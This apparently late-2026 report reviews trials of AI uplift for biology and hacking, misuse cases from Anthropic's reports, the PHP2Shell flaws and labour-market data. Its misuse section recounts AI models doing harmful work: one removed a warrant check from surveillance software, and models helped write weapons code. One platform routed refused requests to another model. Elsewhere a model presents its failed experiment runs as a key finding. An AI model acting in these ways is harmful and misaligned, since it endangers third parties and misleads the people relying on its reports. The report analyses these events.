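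Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, and people who used AI more did no better at task A. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group's belief that AI was helping them declined, while the internet group grew more convinced that it would have helped. If would-be attackers share the internet group's belief, widespread AI could lead more of them to try, even where it wouldn't help them succeed. An uplift trial can't measure this effect because the researchers ask everyone to try.

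The completion rates don't transfer directly to a real attack. Active Site supplied a fully stocked laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project. These conditions probably made a novice's job easier than it would be in reality. But a determined person could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, and could study outside working hours, which its rules forbade.

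### Four times as accurate on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for work done entirely on a computer. Its 57 novices were given difficult problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

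They still got most answers wrong. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* gives the underlying accuracy as about 5% without AI and 17% with it. (Those rounded figures imply a ratio nearer 3.4, so the published ratio probably includes a statistical adjustment.)

Novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The comparison is not quite fair, because the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time. The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices used them. The novices evidently ignored good answers or asked poor questions, so uplift could increase as people get better at using AI, even if the models stay the same.

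The design was also weaker than Active Site's. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background alternated between working with and without AI, instead of being assigned at random. But a fourfold difference is hard to attribute to that alone, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found something similar. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that non-experts using AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for a sensitive experiment, compared with people using only the internet. This means their success rate was less than 4.7 times as high. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 34% of the AI group would have.

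Zhang and colleagues' participants mostly used models from the same generation as those in the Active Site trial, so progress in AI can't explain the contrast. A September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), infers that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work. This is plausible because a correct answer is enough in a written test, while in a laboratory a person must recognise the correct answer, carry it out by hand and repeat this for every later step.

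### What experts gain

Experts may gain more from AI than novices. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, which beginners often can't. In a test that OpenAI published in 2024, 50 experts and 50 students planned biological tasks with or without GPT-4. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

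Later models helped experts more. Anthropic reported that PhD-level biologists were about twice as successful at a written virology exercise with Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025, as with the internet alone. In its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic reported a trial with 33 people. Biologists with AI scored 0.64 out of 1 for their plans, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference. The graders judged none of the plans fully viable.

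One serious error can ruin an otherwise excellent plan, so a rise in the average score from 0.37 to 0.64 may not bring anyone much closer to a working weapon. It could also mean that only a few errors remain and that the next model will remove them. The average doesn't distinguish between these cases. The participants only wrote plans, so nobody knows how many could have carried one out.

### Bad advice or clumsy hands

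The Active Site result seemed to support the view that laboratory skill is the real obstacle. RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio checked this against the participants' notebooks and chat records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that to succeed at core task B, participants first had to choose the right materials and approach, which they could do at a computer, and then carry out the work by hand.

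In the AI group, 60 of the 77 people got as far as requesting materials. Of these, 33 used the right materials in their last attempt, and 29 of those also used the right approach. The other 31 of the 60 were following plans that could not have worked, however well they carried them out. The original analysis counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, and only 12 finished, which made it look as if 44 had failed at the practical stage. But many people had requested several items, including wrong ones, and their notebooks showed that they then used the wrong ones.

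On this count, the success rate at the practical stage was as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). Hong and colleagues also noticed that the models frequently gave wrong answers about this task. If better advice had led all 60 people to the right approach, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have finished, compared with the 18% of the internet group who did. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who noticed bad advice may also have been better in the laboratory.

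Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that held these people back, and that they handle badly worded questions much better than the 2025 models did. They expect that a new trial could find greater uplift. This is the strongest reason not to be reassured by the 2025 result, but it concerns only the quality of the advice. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of whether novices finish more often with the newer models.

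### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down or explain, such as a practised hand movement or a sense that an experiment is going wrong. Many people regard it as the main protection against biological attacks by amateurs. If they are right, a chatbot that answers every question correctly would still leave an amateur without all the skills needed for an attack.

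Romero-Severson and colleagues write that skill, rather than knowledge, is often the main barrier for an untrained person. Aum Shinrikyo had a trained virologist but still failed with biological weapons, which also suggests that knowledge isn't enough. In Active Site's trial, both groups found videos of people doing the work more useful than any AI model's descriptions of it.

Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that "tacit knowledge" covers skills that vary widely in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision, or weeks without. Recognising common failures takes weeks to months, and diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. Those skills are already common, since American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees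 in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter one international engineering biology competition each year.

Active Site's results partly support both sides. The planners had expected core task A to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it with neither a mentor nor AI. That supports Jia and colleagues' view that critics exaggerate the difficulty of basic skills. But more than 90% of participants failed to complete three core tasks in eight weeks, even with a laboratory provided. Students who learn quickly at university also have teachers and classmates to correct them, which is help that somebody planning an attack would have to avoid.

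The two sides disagree most about whether a dangerous project needs expert judgement. Jia and colleagues accept that the need for such judgement is a real barrier for novices, but say the simplest projects don't require it. Outsiders can't easily check this claim, because publishing a full argument for it would reveal how to do harm.

If a project does need judgement, AI might supply some of it. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 points at which real laboratories had to decide what to do next. The two best, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria for the decision the laboratory actually made. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, although one-sentence hints showed that they had the necessary knowledge. This was a company's own test, with one run per task, and a laboratory's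 actual decision isn't always the best one. But the result suggests that today's AI would help most when its user already knows enough to give such hints.

SecureBio staff contributed to Zhang and colleagues' study, the reanalysis and the essay on tacit knowledge, so these are not three independent challenges to the reassuring view. Still, the reanalysis shifts the dispute to why novices fail. Better chatbots will help only slowly if novices lack manual skill, but each new model could remove part of the obstacle if the cause is wrong advice.

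### Trials that take longer than the models last

A literature search in mid-2026 found 11 relevant trials, but none tested AI in a laboratory with experts, or even with people who had some experience. This is the most important group to test, because in Sandberg and Nelson's model the few capable actors often pose more danger than the many weak ones. AI might also bring capable actors to a dangerous level first, since they have the least left to learn. A trial with novices could therefore find no effect while the risk from trained people was rising.

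Such trials are hard to run. A researcher who co-wrote the Active Site study explained in an essay for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define in original research than in an established procedure. Research on dangerous subjects also needs stricter oversight.

Even a trial with novices is slow. The Active Site study cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Developers launched four frontier models during the study, and by the time Hong and colleagues published the results in February 2026, the models they had tested were no longer the best available. The METR essay proposes a large trial every six months, with quicker written tests for each model in between, and suggests that staff are a tighter limit than money.

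A fair comparison group is also becoming harder to find. Active Site had to block AI summaries in search engines, and four people in its internet group still admitted to using AI occasionally. As AI becomes part of every search, hardly anyone will use the internet without AI, as an internet-only group is meant to.

One solution is to compare two AI models instead. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using either a newer or an older Claude model. Those with the newer one needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. A similar biology trial could show whether a new model adds to the danger, but not how dangerous the old one already was.

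The METR essay's six-monthly schedule depends on developers being able to correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a model on sale gives novices too much help, its developer can tighten the safeguards that week, but if the model's weights were open, the result would come too late for the developer to do this.

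## Recorded misuse of deployed AI

Developers can learn how people misuse a model already on sale by examining the accounts they ban, without running a trial. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic chose these from a larger set of banned accounts because it knew enough about what their users had done.

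### How much AI helps unskilled hackers

Anthropic's staff matched each user's activity to a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. On average, the least skilled users got help from AI with about 16 techniques, and the most skilled with about 20.

This bears on the fear that AI will give people who already want to do harm the ability to do it. Breaking into a company takes many steps, and a criminal who can write a convincing email may not know what to do once inside the network. If AI had helped beginners only with the easy steps, they would have used it for far fewer techniques than the experts did. Hacking also differs from laboratory work because AI can carry out many of the steps itself, so a beginner's lack of manual skill doesn't matter.

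Beginners may still be much worse at hacking than experts, despite the small gap. The figures count only the techniques for which people used Claude, and experts may use others without its help. The figures also don't measure how well anyone used a technique or whether the attack succeeded. Beginners who made no progress may have left too little evidence for Anthropic to include them.

The danger from these users appears to have grown during the year. The company scored each user from 0 to 100 by adding up points for the threat the person posed, how much the AI contributed, and the actual or potential harm (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). The share of users who scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

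In the second half of the year, people used AI somewhat less to prepare attacks and more to work inside networks they had already entered. The median user got help with 16 techniques in both halves. Using AI inside a network is still unusual. Two-thirds of the users had AI write malicious software, but only 54 of the 832 used it to move from one computer to another within a victim's network. Those 54 scored about ten points above the average.

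Guru and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.28 between people's technical skill and the rest of their risk score, so differences in skill account for about 8% of the variation. They admit that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. A better model could also raise the score of a user who had learned nothing, since the score includes the AI's contribution. But that would still be a real change, and it is what people mean when they say that AI makes weak attackers more capable.

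One group of users, state-sponsored spies whom Anthropic caught in 2025, got the maximum score of 100. They used 30 techniques, no more than many medium-risk users did, but unlike those users, they had built software around Claude that let it carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Building that software took skill, so expertise still mattered.

### One person in place of a team

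That advantage did not last long. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes public software that does much of the same job for anyone who downloads it. The report sorts cases of misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026 into seven areas. The table gives one example from each.

| Area | Example | Known result |
|---|---|---|
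| Hacking | One activist attacked European political parties, media and think tanks | Got inside at least 14 of 42 targets |
| Influence | A French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites | Nearly 9,000 articles, but few signs of real readers |
| Surveillance | One consultant built a phone-monitoring system for Mali's intelligence service | The system covers about 25 million SIM cards |
| Fraud | A Chinese studio filled dating apps with AI characters | At least 25,000 people chatted with them in two weeks |
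| Biology | A scientist planned experiments on bird flu | Mostly clerical help from weak models |
| Conventional weapons | A group in Yemen wrote guidance software for a rocket | A test flight apparently failed |
| Copying models | Chinese AI companies sent Claude millions of queries to train their own models | Alibaba alone sent over 151 million in three months |

The activist in the first row, working alone, stole a political campaign platform's records on about 140,000 people, including their political opinions, and built a search engine that combined such records with data from earlier leaks. Anyone who found it on the dark web could search by name for people connected to the targeted movement. The activist used stolen access codes for AI services, so other customers paid for the computing and the activity appeared to be theirs.

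Profit-seeking criminals worked in a similar way. One group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. It also collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens in about 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all of the work. In another case, two of the people behind attacks on roughly fifty organisations were undergraduates at a Chinese university.

The evidence doesn't fully support Anthropic's conclusion that intent now distinguishes states from small groups better than sophistication does. The company picked its most notable cases, and nobody knows how many similar attempts failed. The attackers mostly relied on familiar weaknesses, such as stolen passwords and unpatched devices, so their success against careless companies doesn't show that they could get into a well-defended military network.

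The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that AI has made ordinary attacks cheaper. Suppose an attack takes $10,000 of skilled labour and works one time in twenty. It is profitable only against victims who would yield more than $200,000. If AI cuts the cost to $500 without improving the chance of success, the attack becomes profitable against any victim who would yield more than $10,000. Criminals would then have a reason to attack the neglected small organisations that Murphy and Stone worry about.

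### Governments with smaller staffs

AI can also save governments labour, and some of the most troubling cases involve states. A consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering for a system that collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The system writes a dossier on the owner of any phone number, and the consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant. Anthropic banned the account, but this did not affect the system, which was already running on local computers with a different AI model.

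A Chinese intelligence unit that watches religious groups had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). That office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target.

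These cases give some support to Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's fear that AI will let rulers do without officials who might refuse an order. Nobody in them used AI to seize power, but a spy agency that needs one office instead of many teams has fewer people who could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

AI helped propagandists less. The French agency published in about 20 languages and had more than 250 fake accounts comment on its articles, but hardly any real people seem to have noticed. Anthropic found the same in most of its nine influence cases. State media reached the largest real audiences, for example through a radio station in the Central African Republic that broadcast Russian talking points every day. The work of writing had apparently not been holding propagandists back, and producing articles more easily did not get them an audience. But Anthropic stopped several of these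 operations early, and it can't directly track the material once it leaves Claude.

### Scientists, not loners

The biology cases look nothing like Amodei's disturbed loner with a genius in his pocket. All five involved working scientists:

- One wanted help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. A military institute was to host the work. Safeguards blocked the requests.
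- Another spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards confined the work to Anthropic's weakest models.
- Claude drafted an entire grant application in about an hour on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade the immune system. Safeguards let this through because the stated aim was to weaken a virus.
- A researcher in a state-supported programme built a catalogue of animal venoms and a system for designing new molecules from them. The stated purpose was to find painkillers and other medicines.
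- A researcher redesigned toxins for a national programme and told Claude to keep their identities vague in progress reports.

Anthropic does not claim that any of these people meant harm, and it withholds their names and countries. Such work can lead to a vaccine as well as a weapon. Klein said the company did not know whether anyone intended to turn the chikungunya research into a weapon, according to The Next Web.

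Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. It says that most were ordinary civilian science, though some could also have had harmful uses. Some of the press coverage was more alarming than these findings. McPhillips's CNN article, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes the efforts as potentially concerning activity.

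The cases fit the view that the present danger comes mainly from people who already have skill and backing, but they are little help in estimating how many loners there are. Anthropic's 30-day search was for state institutions, so it would not have found a lone amateur. The company's strictest biological safeguards are meant to stop novices from making known weapons, but it does not say how many people they have turned away. In the simple model of misuse, m is the share of people who try, and a count of serious requests for help with mass killing would be some of the best evidence on it. Companies could publish such a count without revealing anything dangerous, although they would have to separate real intent from curiosity, fiction and tests of the safeguards.

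The people in the six weapons cases also had expertise already. Three of the cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The group in Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a family of missiles and a ballistic missile that it hoped would fly more than 2,000 kilometres. It used separate copies of Claude to write code, do research and check the code. Within hours of a test that apparently failed, the group asked Claude what had gone wrong.

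In Russia, an apparently small freelance team wrote software for a swarm of attack drones that could choose a target, including a person, and detonate without a human decision. The team loaded code onto real circuit boards but tested the swarm only in simulation. A researcher in China built software for planning attacks on air defences and changed its default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. In each case Claude took the place of some software engineers, but it did not supply the rocket motor, the explosives or the drones. Anthropic has no evidence that the Yemeni group ended up with a working weapon.

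### What a company's records leave out

None of the published cases is a mass-casualty attack, but this is less reassuring than it seems. In the highest-risk row of the simple model, a billion users carry out an average of one successful attack a year. Even at that rate, there would be a 37% chance of no attack in a given year. AI also reached a billion people only recently, so the record at that scale is short.

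Anthropic warns that its cases are not typical misuse. It published the ones it considered most notable and novel, so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is or whether it is growing. Outsiders can't check the biology cases without the names. The company also concludes that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through programmes for trusted users. It would run such a programme itself, though strict checks could also drive customers away.

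The records are also limited to people who used Anthropic's service. The researcher who wrote the air-defence software connected it to another model on a private network. The scientists who wanted help with chikungunya used a platform that forwarded requests to a competitor's model when Claude refused them. Anthropic learned of these other models only because the same people also used Claude, so it would have missed anyone who used only open-weight models.

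The misuse did not involve Anthropic's strongest models, the Fable and Mythos series, except in one case of model copying. Anthropic's tighter safeguards on these models may have worked, or more careful people may have escaped notice. Either way, the records mostly show what people did with AI that was already behind the frontier.

### Fraud and floods of text

Fraud needs no rare materials or scientific training, so AI can help an ordinary criminal immediately. In April 2026, the dating-app studio had more than 4,700 AI characters, which sent about 2.36 million messages in two weeks. A person writing one message a minute for eight hours a day would send 480, so matching that output would take about 350 people working every day. Users paid to keep chatting and had no way to tell which matches were real. Anthropic does not say how much money users lost.

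The studio still hired real people for live video calls, and about a quarter of the profiles belonged to them. Video is no longer a reliable check either. In 2024, Hong Kong police said a finance worker had sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. The worker's employer was the engineering firm Arup.

Police figures can't easily show what share of fraud depends on AI, because victims often don't know whether a person or a machine wrote the messages they received. Many scams that used AI would also have happened without it, so their total losses would overstate AI's effect.

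Machine-written text can also overwhelm institutions that have to read what people send them, even when nobody intends a crime. The science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* stopped accepting stories for several weeks in 2023 because so many were machine-written. A court or a benefits office can't stop accepting submissions in this way. In early 2026, the volunteers who maintain curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports of security flaws after receiving many worthless ones written by AI. An expert may need hours to disprove a false report that took seconds to send.

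### The race to repair PHP

A correct report of a security flaw can cause far more work than a false one. In 2026, security researchers using AI found two flaws, called PHP2Shell, in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws could let an intruder run code on a server without logging in. News of them leaked before fixes were ready, which started a race between attackers and developers.

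PHP's developers published emergency fixes for PHP2Shell on 21 October, and some websites went into maintenance mode as a precaution, according to Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), written that day. Amazon's security team traced one attempt to exploit the flaw to 17 October, four days before the fixes, according to Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) and other reports. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that a security firm's decoy servers received a suspicious request about 16 hours before the fixes were released.

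Five days later, the feared wave of break-ins had not come. One laboratory had counted more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. But the confirmed successes were on decoy servers that a researcher had made easy to attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks also withdrew its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

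There were already victims by then. On 28 October, The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reported on a break-in that researchers had observed three days earlier. Suspected China-linked attackers, who had apparently used AI to help write their tools, had picked 240 targets and taken full control of 25 servers, three of them in a network with ties to the US government. If no victims are known in the first days of an incident, that may only be because nobody has found them yet.

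Even so, 25 servers is very few compared with the nearly 30 million that still lacked the fixes two weeks after the release, according to Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026). Garfinkel and Dafoe's model predicts this weakness when people leave fixes uninstalled, but attackers did not exploit it on anything like that scale.

One reason is that an attack that works on one server may fail on another with different settings. The security firm Trail of Bits had a version that worked on many common configurations, according to its chief executive, but had not released it. Unpatched servers were therefore safe partly because a reliable attack was hard to build and partly because people who had built one held it back. Better AI would make such attacks easier to build, and widespread access would mean relying on the restraint of many more people.

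Finding the bug did not strictly require AI. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a few of PHP's maintainers had known about it for two years. PHP users needed a second round of fixes within two weeks, and in late November *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) described a related flaw that reopened the same line of attack.

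By December, Irei (2026) was asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted to this and other flaws found by AI. The small number of known victims can't settle the question, because there might have been many more if nobody had hurried to take websites offline and install the fixes.

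## What experiments and labour data show about work

AI's effects are easier to measure at work than in hacking, because employers record calls, sales and hours, and can give an AI assistant to some workers and not to others. Early trials of this kind suggested that AI would narrow the gap between strong and weak workers.

### Who gains from an assistant

In 2023 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported on about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer had introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. Novices and the least skilled gained about 34%, while the best agents hardly gained. The assistant had learned from past conversations, so it passed on the best agents' habits to people who lacked them. The same year, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants. With AI, below-average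 consultants improved their scores by 43% and above-average consultants by 17%.

On one task that the researchers had designed so that AI would tend to get it wrong, the consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. Workers need judgement to reject bad advice, and weaker workers may have less of it. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser, the stronger owners did about 15% better and the struggling ones about 8% worse, apparently because the struggling owners asked it about harder problems.

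AI can also slow experts down. In a METR trial in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on code they knew well when they could use AI, yet they believed it had made them 20% faster. In the biology trials, novices with AI did several times better on written problems but hardly any better in the laboratory.

AI seems to help weaker workers most when it can give them a good answer, and stronger workers most when someone has to judge the answer. All these trials used models that are now old. 2026 models give bad advice less often, which might shift the advantage back to weaker workers. The trials also didn't test what happens when everyone has AI, since the support agents had the assistant but their customers did not. Customers who can get the same answer from their own AI may not contact support at all.

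### Bargaining with unequal agents

When an AI acts for its user instead of advising them, the user's own skill may matter less and the quality of the model more. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a test in which 69 of the company's employees, each with $100 to spend, bought and sold their belongings through AI agents. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted, and the agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without asking for approval.

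Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two, every employee's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The employees didn't know that the models differed.

People whose agents ran on Opus, the better model, closed about two more deals each than people whose agents ran on Haiku. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. The average price was about $20. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference after Anthropic adjusted for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices.

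People with the weaker model did not notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 meant a fair deal, participants rated Haiku's deals 4.06 and Opus's 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku did, a split that could easily be chance.

In Anthropic's trading experiment, using Haiku instead of the stronger Opus model cost people roughly an eighth of the price on each deal. That would be $2,500 on a $20,000 car, though nobody knows whether the gap would be as large for goods whose value people check carefully. The traders were volunteers from an AI company dealing with their own colleagues, and Anthropic sells the model that won. But the direction of the result is plausible. Opus sellers got $24.18 on average from Haiku buyers and only $18.63 from Opus buyers, which shows why equal access matters in bargaining.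 If everyone had the same model, nobody would lose money to a better one. Today's access looks more like Anthropic's mixed markets, where some people had Opus and others had Haiku, because free ChatGPT users have a much weaker model than subscribers.

### Most of the requirements, none of the tasks

To find out whether AI could replace its staff, the research institute Epoch AI tests models on its own work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). Graders checked the results against a list of requirements they would expect a colleague to meet. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026).

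Epoch would still have rejected or revised every piece of work. GPT-6 Astra, for example, ran an experiment on other AI models and allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Fable 5.1 drew a chart too cluttered to read, even though it had many of Epoch's charts as examples.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six recent models tested in November met the standard for employees on any task. Two Claude models reached a contractor's level on one task, analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of ordinary benchmarks. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and settled for their first attempts. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

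A model can meet most of the requirements in a set of tasks and still complete almost none of the tasks. Suppose each task has ten requirements, and the model has the same independent chance of meeting each one.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all ten |
|---|---|
| 65% | 1% |
| 82% | 14% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

Real requirements differ in difficulty, and a model that fails one is probably more likely to fail others. But the table shows how steady improvement could leave an office almost unchanged for years and then change it quickly. Epoch has already dropped one simple chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

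Epoch is a small organisation, and its staff may have been strict because they were judging whether a machine could do their jobs. The Remote Labor Index instead tests AI on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare the AI's work with what a paid professional delivered, and count a project as automated if a client would accept the AI's version. The best system automated 2.5% of projects when the index first appeared. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5, which is no longer the newest model, later automated 15.8%, with help from better software around the model.

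Even a score near 100% would not mean that AI could replace freelancers. As Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, the tasks in such tests are well defined and relatively self-contained. Somebody has already talked to the client, worked out what they want and written it down.

### The American labour market in late 2026

There is no mass unemployment yet, as we would expect if AI still fails at most whole projects. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, but the economy lost 6,000 jobs when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, and officials cut their earlier estimates for September and October by 78,000 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

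Unemployment fell slightly that month because about 178,000 people left the labour force. The official rate counts people without jobs as unemployed only if they are looking for work. If 96 people in a town have jobs and four are looking, unemployment is 4%. If one of the four gives up, the rate drops to about 3%, although nobody has found a job. AI could therefore displace people without raising the rate if they retired early or went back to college.

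Economists disagreed about the November figures. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called the report "awesomely strong", because most people who want a job have one. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a market with little hiring or firing. AI is not an obvious cause of that month's losses. Hotels, restaurants and other leisure businesses lost 31,000 jobs, the most of any sector Rainey lists, and chatbots do little of that work. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) points to high interest rates and inflation.

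The investment bank Goldman Sachs finds that companies have blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs since May 2023, and that building data centres has created 319,000 extra construction jobs, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. The layoffs come to about 5,000 a month, in a country where employers ordinarily lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month. Only about 1,200 came in October, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*.

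The count of layoffs attributed to AI could be too high, because companies choose the reasons they give. One that hired too many people a few years ago may prefer to tell investors that AI has made it efficient. The count could also be too low. It includes only cuts that companies announced and attributed to AI, according to *高盛AI报告* (2026), a summary of Goldman Sachs's findings by the Chinese financial site 中财网, so it leaves out jobs that disappear when firms stop replacing people who leave.

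Subtracting one of Goldman's figures from the other does not show that AI has created 111,000 jobs. Many of the people in the first figure have presumably found other work since. International Business Times UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) notes that the second figure is an estimate of how far construction employment has risen above its normal trend since 2022. A laid-off graphic designer can't easily become an electrician, and many of the construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

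### Productivity and the workers' share

If AI were already doing much of the work in the US, each hour of human work would produce much more. For example, if firms replaced 5% of all working hours with AI and produced as much as before, output per hour would rise by a little over 5%. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. AI may have contributed some of this growth, but the total does not look like AI is starting to take over much of the country's work.

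The figures on pay look worse for workers. International Business Times reported in December that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of third-quarter gross domestic income, which is everything that people and companies earn from production in the country. If the rest of the year is similar, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees got less than half.

Economists who expect AI to shift income from workers to owners would predict a fall like this, but several other things push down employees' share of gross domestic income. The share has mostly been falling since the 1970s, long before chatbots, and it leaves out the earnings of the self-employed. Gross domestic income also includes the cost of replacing worn-out equipment, so an economy that buys many short-lived computer chips will show a lower share for employees even if nobody's pay falls.

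Inflation can also lower the labour share. Rainey reports that hourly wages rose 3% over the year while prices rose 3.7%, so an hour's pay bought about 0.7% less. If output per hour rose 2.1% at the same time, and nothing else changed, a labour share of 50% would fall to about 48.6% within a year. This estimate is rough because it mixes consumer prices with the prices companies receive. The labour share would fall by the same amount if employers had been slow to raise wages after fuel prices jumped, with no AI involved.

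### Young workers and other countries

National totals could hide a large effect on a small group. Beginners are the most likely group to be affected, because employers often give them the routine work that AI does best. An August 2026 study from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab estimated that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been, according to Faisal (2026), in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023*. A year earlier, the same lab had used a large payroll company's records to estimate a relative fall of 13%. Employment of older people in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

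This is the best evidence so far that AI is displacing some workers. The Stanford researchers compared exposed occupations with others, which helps rule out a general slump, since a slump would tend to hurt young people in every occupation. But technology firms hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and higher interest rates hit them hard. Since many young people in exposed occupations work in technology, the comparison may not fully rule out those causes. Wilkins reports that Goldman also finds unemployment among young technology workers to be above the industry average. In August the bank described AI's effects as limited to a narrow set of industries and workers, but by late October it reported in a memo that they had spread to finance, telecommunications and administrative services.

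Danish data are more reassuring, but older. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, they found no significant effect on either, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. Chatbot users saved about 3% of their working time. These records are better evidence than layoff announcements because researchers can use them to follow workers from one employer to the next. But they end in 2024, when AI mostly answered questions and could not yet work through a long task by itself.

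We can learn little about poorer countries from either of these. A call centre in Manila or Nairobi may lose its foreign clients to AI even if no local company adopts it, and the layoffs would then occur in a different country from the one where businesses bought the software.

### What displacement would look like

A fall in employment can have several causes, and pay and output help to tell them apart.

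| What is happening in an occupation | Employment | Pay | Amount of work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers are buying less | Falls | Stalls or falls | Falls |
| Fewer people want the job | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| AI helps workers, and demand grows | Rises | Rises | Rises |
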